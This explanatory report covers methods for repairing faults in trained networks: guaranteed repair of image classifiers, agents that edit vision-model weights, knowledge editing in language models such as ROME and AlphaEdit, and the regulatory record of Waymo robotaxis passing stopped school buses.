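The first output is low enough only if Δa is at least 0.6. Setting Δa to 0.6 lowers the second output to −1.9, so Δb has to raise it by at least 1.7, which takes a change of about 1.13. The outputs are then −0.8 and −0.2, as required. This repair is possible because unit b is off at 0.5, so changing its weight can correct the second output without affecting the first. The earlier two-weight example had no repair.

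The repair also changes outputs that nobody listed. At x = 2, the output rises from −1 to about 0.07. Near x = 1, it changes from −1 to about −1.6 just below 1 and −0.47 just above. The output jumps there because unit b's weight has changed but the unit still switches on at the old place.

For a longer list, the method either finds the smallest change to the chosen layer's weights that satisfies every requirement or proves that no change to that layer can. Even a small change to the weights can greatly alter behaviour elsewhere.

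The method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every picture on a line between a clear digit and a foggy version of it. The points where units switch on or off divide this line into segments, and the output of this type of network changes at a constant rate within each one. If the requirements hold at both ends of a segment, they hold everywhere in between.

### Accuracy lost elsewhere

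Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, which they limited to nine categories. It correctly classified 93.6% of about 500 ordinary pictures but only 18.6% of 752 pictures from a collection that networks often misclassify. They repaired it on up to 752 of these difficult pictures and measured how much accuracy it lost on the ordinary ones. The table compares the results with those of fine-tuning at two settings.

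| Pictures to repair | Points lost, guaranteed repair | Points lost, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 and 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 and 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 and 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 and 13.4 |

Both methods corrected every listed picture, but fine-tuning reduced accuracy on other pictures more. A more cautious version, which changed only one layer and stopped early, did not reduce accuracy but got at most 28% of the listed pictures right.

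The reported figures make guaranteed repair look somewhat better than it is. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried ten layers and reported the one that lost the least accuracy on the same ordinary pictures. Changes to early layers did much more damage. The 752 pictures also had no common feature, so the researchers couldn't test whether the repair worked on similar pictures. The experiment therefore shows that the repair corrected a list of mistakes, but not that it removed a fault.

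A test on handwritten digits measured how repairing errors on foggy images affected accuracy on clear ones. The original network classified 96.5% of clear digits and 19.5% of foggy ones correctly. Guaranteed repair on 100 lines between clear and foggy digits raised accuracy on foggy digits to 62.4% but lowered it on clear ones by 2.4 percentage points. Fine-tuning with a good setting reached 79.5% on foggy digits and lost 3.2 points on clear ones, a result many developers would prefer. With a poor setting, it reached only 57.2% and lost 31.4 points. With just 10 lines, guaranteed repair improved accuracy on foggy digits slightly more than the better fine-tuning run did, and lost 1.3 points on clear digits instead of 8.3. Guaranteed repair therefore seems to have the greatest advantage when the developer has few examples.

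The method worked best on a small network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, where the researchers could write down a safety requirement. They repaired the network on ten flat slices of its input space and tested it on other points. The repair corrected 5,176 of 5,466 earlier violations and caused no errors on 5,466 points that had been right. Fine-tuning corrected slightly more violations but caused 650 new errors.

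### Sixteen repair methods compared

You and colleagues compared 16 methods under the same conditions. They had found 36 in the literature but left out most of the others because they couldn't reproduce or adapt them. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method was not in the comparison, although two other methods that repair individual layers were. The tests used five networks:

| Pictures | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair |
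|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.9% |
| UTKFace, faces | FaceNet | 11 | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, objects | VGG16 | 42 | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-10S, objects with and without colour | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.5% |
| ImageNet, objects | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.7% |

For each network, the researchers used one set of pictures for the repair and a different set for the final test. They ran every method three times. The repair rate is the share of the old network's test errors that the new network gets right, so it measures whether a repair carries over to new pictures. The averages for the three families were:

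| What the methods change | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network (6 methods) | 14.8% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Selected layers (2 methods) | 6.0% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Selected neurons (8 methods) | 7.3% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Methods that change the whole network corrected the most errors but also caused the most negative flips. Repairs limited to a few neurons did not protect accuracy and had the worst average result, perhaps because changing individual neurons disrupts how they work together. These figures exclude cases in which a method couldn't run or lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

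Of the 63 combinations of method and network that produced results, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy. Ten of those used methods that change the whole network.

The methods also worked less well on larger networks. Apricot trains several smaller models on parts of the data and moves the network's weights towards those of the models that classified a picture correctly. On the digits, it corrected over 70% of errors and raised accuracy by 1.18%. On CIFAR-10S, it corrected 2.6% of errors and lowered accuracy slightly, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

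No method was among the best on every measure. HUDD raised accuracy by about 5% on CIFAR-10S, but it made all five networks easier to fool with deliberately altered pictures. INNER reduced unequal treatment of racial groups by 34% on the faces, but attacks on the digit network succeeded 99.7% of the time after INNER repaired it. 3M-DNN, which changes one part of the network at a time, caused no negative flips on the digits but increased unequal treatment on the faces by 44%. GenMuNN corrected nothing on four of the five networks, which is the main reason it caused almost no negative flips on any of them.

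You et al. reduced some of these side effects by combining the predictions of the old and repaired networks. But the company then has to run both networks, and the method doesn't remove the cause of the side effects.

The low repair rates are strong evidence against relying on these methods for general improvement, but weaker evidence about whether they can fix a single known fault. The test errors included everything each network got wrong, and many may have had little in common. A fault such as failing to detect child pedestrians gives training a more consistent target, which may help explain why fine-tuning worked well in the simulated car.

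### An agent that edits weights

A language model can also inspect a network and rewrite its weights directly, without training it. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, set up as an agent that could use software tools and decide what to do next. The agent could read all the weights of a vision model and run the model up to 50 times on batches of pictures, but it could not use gradients. In most rounds, the researchers didn't tell the agent whether anything was wrong.

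They counted a repair as successful if it restored at least 80% of the performance that the fault had cost. Success depended heavily on whether the agent had correctly identified the fault:

| Diagnosis | Faulty models | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 124 | 115 |
| Partly correct | 25 | 8 |
| Wrong | 13 | 0 |

The zero is partly automatic because in 12 runs the agent declared a faulty model sound, so it had no fault to repair. It did not edit any of the 21 models that really were sound, a good result given that it could have changed any weight.

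But the researchers had planted all the faults themselves in working models. The faults imitated errors that can occur when engineers move a model from one system to another, such as reversing the colour channels of the pictures, storing weights in the wrong order, or swapping the coordinates of the boxes that a detector draws around objects. Nearly all of these faults had an exact or almost exact inverse, so a suitable edit could restore the original performance. For example, if a grid of weights had been flipped, an edit could flip it back.

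In one case, the researchers had added 6 to the number that makes a detector favour "background" over any object. The detector has one such number for each category, and ordinary training keeps their sum close to zero. Two agents found that the sum was 6.03 and that the excess was all in the background entry, so they subtracted it. This repair is much more like correcting a typing error in a program than teaching a network a distinction it never learned.

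Once the researchers knew the kinds of fault, they could write an ordinary script that repaired 30 of 48 models, compared with the agent's 33. The agent had a larger advantage on five new kinds of fault, where it repaired all 15 models and the script repaired four. However, the researchers had chosen these faults knowing that the script didn't cover them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real faults can be messier than the ones they planted.

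### Mistakes learned from data

The 115 successes out of 124 don't apply to a fault like the one in Google Photos. That fault was learned, not introduced by scrambling a network that could already tell the pictures apart, so there were no earlier weights to restore. A developer may know exactly which pictures a network has learned to get wrong and still not know which weights would correct the errors.

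*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) tested agents on correcting mistakes that a network had learned. Some tasks were to stop the network from confusing one category with another, and others were to correct its classification of sketches it had gotten wrong. For each task, the agents received eight failing examples with the right labels, so they did not have to find the fault. They also received 64 examples whose classification was supposed to stay the same.

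The agents almost always edited the final layer. This layer calculates a score for each category from a list of features f(x), numbers that earlier layers have computed from picture x. A typical edit involves three steps:

1. Average the features of the failing examples and subtract the average features of the other examples. Call the difference d.
2. Add βd to the weights for the right category, where β sets the size of the edit.
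3. Subtract βd from the weights for the wrong category.

The score for the right category then rises by β × (d · f(x)) on every picture, and the score for the wrong category falls by the same amount. The edit therefore affects other pictures whose features overlap with d, and the same kind of overlap spreads changes during training. For example, if a network mistakes sketches of horses for dogs, d may partly represent pencil lines, and the edit can then make the network label a sketch of a dog as a horse when it had labelled it correctly before.

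Ropinski and Kranz scored each edit by the share of targeted test errors it corrected, minus the share of previously correct pictures outside the target group that it broke. On networks with ordinary training, the average scores were:

| Task | Network | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused categories, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Confused categories, CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/16 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
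| Confused categories, Entity-30 | ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Misclassified sketches, PACS | ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Misclassified sketches, PACS | ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

These edits corrected a substantial share of the targeted errors, even though the agents had only eight failing examples. But the score gives equal weight to the percentage of targeted errors fixed and the percentage of correct pictures broken, even when the second group is much larger. If a fault affects 100 pictures out of 10,000 and the model classifies 9,000 correctly, an edit that fixes 80% of the targeted errors and breaks 2% of the correct pictures would score 0.78, despite fixing 80 mistakes and adding 180.

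The first edit typically lowered overall accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Later edits recovered part of this, but accuracy still ended 3 to 4 points below its original level. That average also covers tasks in which the agents deliberately moved a category to a different label, so it doesn't show how much corrections alone lowered accuracy.

Ropinski and Kranz also trained networks to be easier to edit. During training, their method makes temporary edits like those the agents make, checks which predictions change, and adjusts the weights so that future edits will have fewer side effects. On the Entity-30 task, this raised the score from 0.46 to 0.79 for GPT-6 Astra and from 0.44 to 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5. It made little difference on the sketches, where ordinary networks were already fairly easy to edit, and edits still reduced overall accuracy. A developer also has to prepare the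 network this way before the fault appears, or retrain it afterwards and risk new negative flips.

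## Changing one fact in a language model

The agents that repaired image classifiers mostly edited the final layer, where each category has its own weights. A language model has no weights labelled for a particular fact, such as which team Lionel Messi plays for. If its training text predates his move to Inter Miami, it will name Paris Saint-Germain. Knowledge editing means finding and changing the weights behind one such answer without retraining the model. The best-known methods usually change the intended answer, but they often make the model wrong about other facts on the same subject, and several wreck the model after 100 to 2,000 edits in a row.

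### How ROME finds a place to edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which looks for the layer that supplies a fact and then changes the weights there. In each layer of a GPT model, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes the result separately at each token.

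To find out which parts matter for a fact, the researchers used a procedure called causal tracing:

1. Give the model the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and record its internal activity at every token and layer.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, each time restoring the recorded activity at one token and layer, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

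In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 statements. Restoring the layer 15 activity at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward network's output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has processed its name.

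### Writing the new fact

The second half of a feed-forward network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. ROME treats the input as a key k, which represents the subject, and the output Wk as a value, which represents what the model recalls about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, and average the inputs to W at the last token. This average is the key k.
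2. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the output of W. A penalty discourages any v that changes how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it still describes a landmark.
3. Change W so that k produces v.

The last step uses the formula

new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. Of all the changes to W that achieve this, this one changes W's outputs for the sampled keys the least, measured by squared error.

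The edit still affects other subjects. For a subject with key k′, the output changes by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This has the same form as the gradient overlap that spreads the effect of ordinary training, except that C⁻¹ gives less weight to features that many keys share. Suppose each key has two numbers, the first large for most subjects and the second large for only a few, so that C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. If the edited subject has the key (1, 1), a subject with the key (1, 0) receives about 1% of the change and one with the key (0, 1) about 99%. Without C, each would receive half. ROME therefore changes most subjects less, but it changes the few that share the edited subject's unusual features more.

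### Three tests of an edit

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 deliberately false facts. They used false facts because a model may already be close to giving a true one, which would make the edit too easy. Their three main tests have become standard:

- The edit holds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- It holds under rewording if the same is true when the question is phrased differently.
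- Unrelated facts stay put if, for similar subjects whose right answer is the old one, the model still prefers that answer. Other Seattle landmarks, for example, should remain in Seattle.

The third test measures locality, which researchers in this field also call specificity. For GPT-2 XL, the results were:

| | Edit holds | Holds when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
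| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning either damaged the model's answers about similar subjects or failed to carry over to new wordings, while ROME did well on both tests. These results were impressive in 2022, but the tests are lenient because they compare the probabilities of only two answers. An edit can pass even if the model would write something else. Each result also describes only one edit. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to maintain them.

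### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. On average, edits carried over best to new wordings when made in the middle layers, where tracing had pointed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this match also held for individual facts. For 652 facts that the model GPT-J had learned, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well a ROME edit worked there.

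Where tracing located a fact was almost unrelated to how well an edit at that layer worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there most strongly.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. This also undermines the original inference, because if an edit succeeds at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, its success can't show that the model stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also designed a version of the editing task to match tracing as closely as possible. Tracing predicted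 success somewhat better on that version, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

### Facts that should change together

When one fact changes, others usually should too. If a model is edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should also name Lily-Rose Depp as Jack's sister. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called these consequences ripple effects and built a benchmark to measure them. They counted only edits that had succeeded, and asked only questions whose underlying facts the model could already state correctly.

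After ROME edited a fact in GPT-2 XL, the model correctly answered only 26.5% of questions about direct logical consequences and about 38% of questions that combined the new fact with another one. With GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for well-known people and places, which have many more connected facts. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits.

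The edits also changed many facts that should have stayed the same, which is more worrying for anyone who wants a local repair. For example, after an edit to the musician Prince's siblings, the model should still name the same mother. GPT-2 XL had answered questions of this kind correctly before editing, but after a ROME edit it got only 37.6% of them right.

The original locality test missed this damage because its questions were about other subjects. ROME's key represents only the subject, so questions about Prince's mother and Prince's siblings both use the same key. ROME optimizes the new value to give the right answer to one of these questions, and its penalty protects only the general description of Prince. This probably explains much of the damage.

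### Many edits in succession

A developer who maintains a model will have more than one fact to correct. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 edits to LLaMA3, a model with eight billion weights, and tested it on a question-answering dataset called ZsRE. Editing with ROME reduced accuracy on the edited questions from 37.0% to 2.0%, and on unrelated questions from 31.9% to 0.7%. On six tests of general ability, including grammar, sentiment and logical inference, scores approached zero after editing with ROME and several other methods.

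A model that reasons step by step can fail after fewer edits. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, and then gave it mathematics problems. Ten ROME edits lowered its average accuracy by 2.74 points. After 100 edits it solved almost none of the problems, although the edits were unrelated to mathematics.

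### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, by some of ROME's developers, makes many edits at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Suppose the columns of K₁ are the keys of the facts to change and those of V₁ are their new values. K₀ holds the keys of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, which should stay as they are. For a first batch of edits, MEMIT looks for the weight change Δ that minimises

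‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term measures the error on the new facts, and the second measures how much the old ones are disturbed. MEMIT therefore allows some damage to old facts if this makes the new ones fit better.

AlphaEdit is designed to remove this trade-off. Before changing the weights, it multiplies the update Δ by a projection matrix P, chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0. This removes every part of the update that would change the layer's outputs for the sampled keys.

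For example, suppose keys have three numbers and the preserved keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The projection then removes any change to the first two weights. If the output for the key (1, 1, 1) has to rise by 3, AlphaEdit raises the third weight by 3 (ignoring a further penalty on large updates), and the preserved outputs stay the same. But the output for (0, 0, 1), which was not in the sample, also rises by 3. AlphaEdit can't edit the key (1, 1, 0), because its output depends only on the two protected weights.

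As with guaranteed repair of image classifiers, the protection covers only the listed inputs. It is also approximate, because a real sample of 100,000 keys uses nearly every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the keys barely use it. AlphaEdit also includes a penalty for disturbing earlier edits, which makes new edits harder to add as their number grows.

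After 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA3, AlphaEdit did far better than the older methods:

| | Edit holds | Holds when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

The results for ROME and MEMIT are worse than they look, because a model that produced nonsense would rank each of the two answers higher about half the time and so score around 50% on every test. AlphaEdit kept the model's general abilities at their original level for 3,000 edits. But it still reduced the score on similar subjects by more than 21 points, so protecting the sampled facts did not protect all related facts.

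Suresh and Hariharan (2026) later repeated the experiment independently in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. They confirmed the main editing scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also made the models worse at general tasks and at deciding which requests to refuse. Results on newer models were uneven. On Llama 3.2-1B, for example, the score on similar subjects fell from 85.1% to 60.0% after 2,000 edits.

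### Tests closer to real use

Most of these results come from tests in which the model never has to write a complete answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took ordinary questions that models had answered wrongly, edited the right answers into the models and asked again. Across six methods, an average of 38.5% of single edits to Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time.

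Two testing practices account for most of the gap. In the first, called teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts each next one, so an early mistake can't lead to others. In the second, the tester cuts off the output at the length of the right answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, correctly wrote "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The usual test would have cut off the second half. When the researchers let Llama-3-8b generate text until it stopped on its own, ROME's success rate fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. Adding instructions to the prompt made the model stop at more sensible points, but the rate was still only 55.6%.

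Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits one after another. For Llama-2-7b-chat the results were:

| Method | Edited questions right | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| A form of fine-tuning (FT-M) | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| WISE | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.5% | 100.0% |

WISE and GRACE store new facts in components added to the original network. GRACE left every unrelated answer unchanged, but this is of little use because it hardly ever produced the new fact when the question came with ordinary instructions.

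MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method reached 30% on 1,000 edits in the researchers' batch experiments with Llama-3-8b. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) also reports better results for joint editing than for successive editing. A developer who keeps the original weights could therefore start again from them for each new fact and make all the edits together. The batch would keep growing, though, and the developer would have to retest the model each time.

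Yang's team did not test AlphaEdit, but Ren and colleagues did. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the edited model gave the new answer to 69.5% of questions and to 55.5% of reworded ones. These results are much better than ROME's near-total failure, but well below the scores above 90% in AlphaEdit's original tests. AlphaEdit also left the small reasoning model's performance in mathematics almost unchanged after 100 edits. When reasoning through a question, however, an edited model could start with the new fact and then return to the old one, or invent an explanation to reconcile the two.

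Researchers disagree about why successive edits do so much damage. Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to directions in which the model's internal activity normally varies very little. Even a small edit can cause a change in these directions that is large compared with the usual variation. For MEMIT, larger relative changes went with worse editing results, but they could both have grown with the number of edits. For AlphaEdit, the relationship was not statistically significant. The theory also doesn't establish that these directions affect the model's answers, and Ren and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis.

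In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead argue that the collapse comes from damage to the strongest directions in the weight matrices. Their method, REVIVE, protects these directions, and they report that it substantially preserved general abilities for up to 20,000 edits. If others can reproduce this, the limit of about 5,000 edits may be specific to AlphaEdit. Both explanations could be partly right, since one concerns the model's activity and the other its weights.

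A developer who runs only the standard editing tests can miss a collapse in the model's general abilities. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 successive edits with five combinations of model and method, using the published settings. Three of the edited models fell to the level of random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Yet their edits succeeded 100% of the time, and the locality tests showed no problem. Anyone who edits a model therefore also needs to test abilities unrelated to the edits.

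### Putting the fact in the prompt

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model the correct fact along with the question. Cohen and colleagues did this by stating the new fact in a sentence that began "Imagine that". LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights, scored an average of 29 points higher on ripple effects with this method than with ROME. The model could combine the added sentence with other facts it had learned, whereas ROME had mostly changed one answer.

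With thousands of corrections, the developer needs a retrieval system, which searches a collection of facts and adds the relevant ones to each prompt. Ren and colleagues compared one such system, SCR, with AlphaEdit after a series of edits to the small reasoning model:

| Questions about | Unedited | AlphaEdit | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new facts | 3.0% | 46.0% | 90.0% |
| The new facts, reworded | 3.0% | 35.0% | 90.0% |
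| Consequences and related facts | 4.4% | 7.6% | 45.3% |
| Unrelated facts | 15.5% | 8.0% | 15.5% |

In the last row, AlphaEdit roughly halved the score, from an already low 15.5% for the unedited model to 8.0%. Retrieval left the score unchanged and did better on every other kind of question. In this study it also outperformed every method that changed the weights.

Even when retrieval supplied the new facts, more than half of the answers to questions about their consequences were wrong. Retrieval also slows every answer, because it adds a search and a longer prompt to process, while an edited model runs as fast as before. The old fact stays in the weights, so the model can still give the old answer if the search misses the correction or if someone uses the model without retrieval.

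Adding a fact to the prompt can also change answers it shouldn't. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, LLaMA kept 78.0% of its right answers to unrelated questions about the same popular subject when the new fact was in the prompt, compared with 20.6% after a ROME edit. The prompt's wording, "Imagine that", may have caused some of the remaining errors by making the question sound hypothetical. LLaMA's failures on ripple questions were also milder with the prompt, because it abstained in 71% of the failures the researchers examined, compared with 45% after a ROME edit. The prompt's side effects disappear when the developer removes the added fact, whereas an edit to the weights is present in every conversation.

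Using both methods together can cause further trouble, because editing may change how a model handles retrieved documents. Anand measured how strongly a model preferred its own remembered answer to a different one in a supplied passage, for facts that nobody had edited. This preference normally varies widely from fact to fact. After 1,000 cautious fine-tuning edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the variation had shrunk by 36%, although the MMLU score was the same to four decimal places. The model had become less able to distinguish reliable passages from unreliable ones.

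## Waymo and stopped school buses: a named fault that outlasted its fixes

In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had to correct the fault in cars that were already driving on public streets, whereas researchers who edit a language model can choose the fault and test the result the same day. Waymo updated the software in November, but more violations followed, and a year later the federal regulator was still trying to establish whether the update had worked. Waymo also reported that its cars caused far fewer pedestrian injuries than human drivers do. The cars could have both this fault and a good injury record, because a fault in a rare situation barely affects an average.

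### Nineteen violations in Austin

When an American school bus is loading or unloading, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped while these signals are on.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car that approached a stopped bus from a side street on 22 September. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

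The school district in Austin, Texas, was already recording them with cameras on its buses. On 5 November Waymo assured the district in a letter that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Austin ISD's lawyers replied on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, and five of them came after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

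Waymo refused the district's demand that it stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

The five later violations are weaker evidence against the update than they seem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, the company installed the update gradually between 5 and 17 November, so some of the five cars may not have had it yet. But if the district described Waymo's letter correctly, the company announced a solution on 5 November, when installation had only begun.

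### What the update changed

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo traced the fault to a change in another part of the software, which predicts what other road users will do. The change came in a release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

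The August release therefore caused a regression, as upgrades to image classifiers often do. Such regressions are hard to foresee. Moving a car out of a bus's way and trying to predict traffic better are both sensible, but together they made cars break the law. Waymo did not specify whether the new prediction method was a neural network, so this part of the case is not clear evidence about learned weights. Waymo says the patch prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way.

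Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses, which implies that they had sometimes done so before. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the August release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November, while the Austin district alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the remaining violations may never have led to a citation, and some may have had a different cause.

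On 10 December Waymo filed a formal recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. The recall added no further repair, because Waymo owned all the cars and had finished updating them on 17 November.

### More violations

That same month the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Waymo said it wanted to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions" (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the number of violations in Austin had reached 24.

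A session like this can show how one manufacturer's lights differ from another's in a camera image. It is much less suited to finding a fault like the one in the August release, which depended on what the car predicted about surrounding traffic. Four hours is also too short to show that a failure has become rare.

### A question to a remote worker

The violation with the most detailed public record happened in Austin at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot enforce them, published its preliminary account in March. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

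1. A school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.
2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it.
4. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another human driver passed the bus.
6. The remote worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
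7. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

The car behaved correctly until a remote worker answered its question wrongly. Testing only the driving software would not have corrected the worker's mistake. Retraining the software to recognise buses better would not have corrected it either, but might have made the question unnecessary. Waymo could also have changed what the remote worker sees, or required stronger confirmation before a car passes a possible school bus. The best fix depends on why the software asked and why the worker gave that answer, and the NTSB's account establishes neither.

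School Bus Fleet's headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is misleading because the NTSB has not determined the probable cause of this incident. It has reported that the remote worker gave a wrong answer. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of the other Austin incidents either, including one two days later that involved a bus on a special-needs route, so it would be just as wrong to assume that remote workers caused those.

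These incidents may have several causes, even though each involved a car passing a stopped bus. A patch for one cause would leave the others in place. For example, if one cause produced 12 of 19 violations, fixing it completely would still leave seven.

### Did the update work?

NHTSA had begun asking about causes before the January incidents. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the cause of each incident and the role of remote assistance, and to say how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

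In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had fixed the defect. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an article on a small website, reports that the total number of incidents is hidden in NHTSA's filing.

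NHTSA's finding is strong evidence that the update did not end the violations, but the update may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo replaced it, while the period after the update lasted nearly a year. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 school weeks, most would have come after the update, yet the weekly number would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8.

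Waymo also did not give the number of encounters in its reply, so "no citations" cannot be turned into a failure rate. A car can illegally pass a bus without being cited if the bus has no camera, and cars meet fewer school buses when schools close for the summer. If cameras had covered 10,000 encounters since March without a violation, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000.

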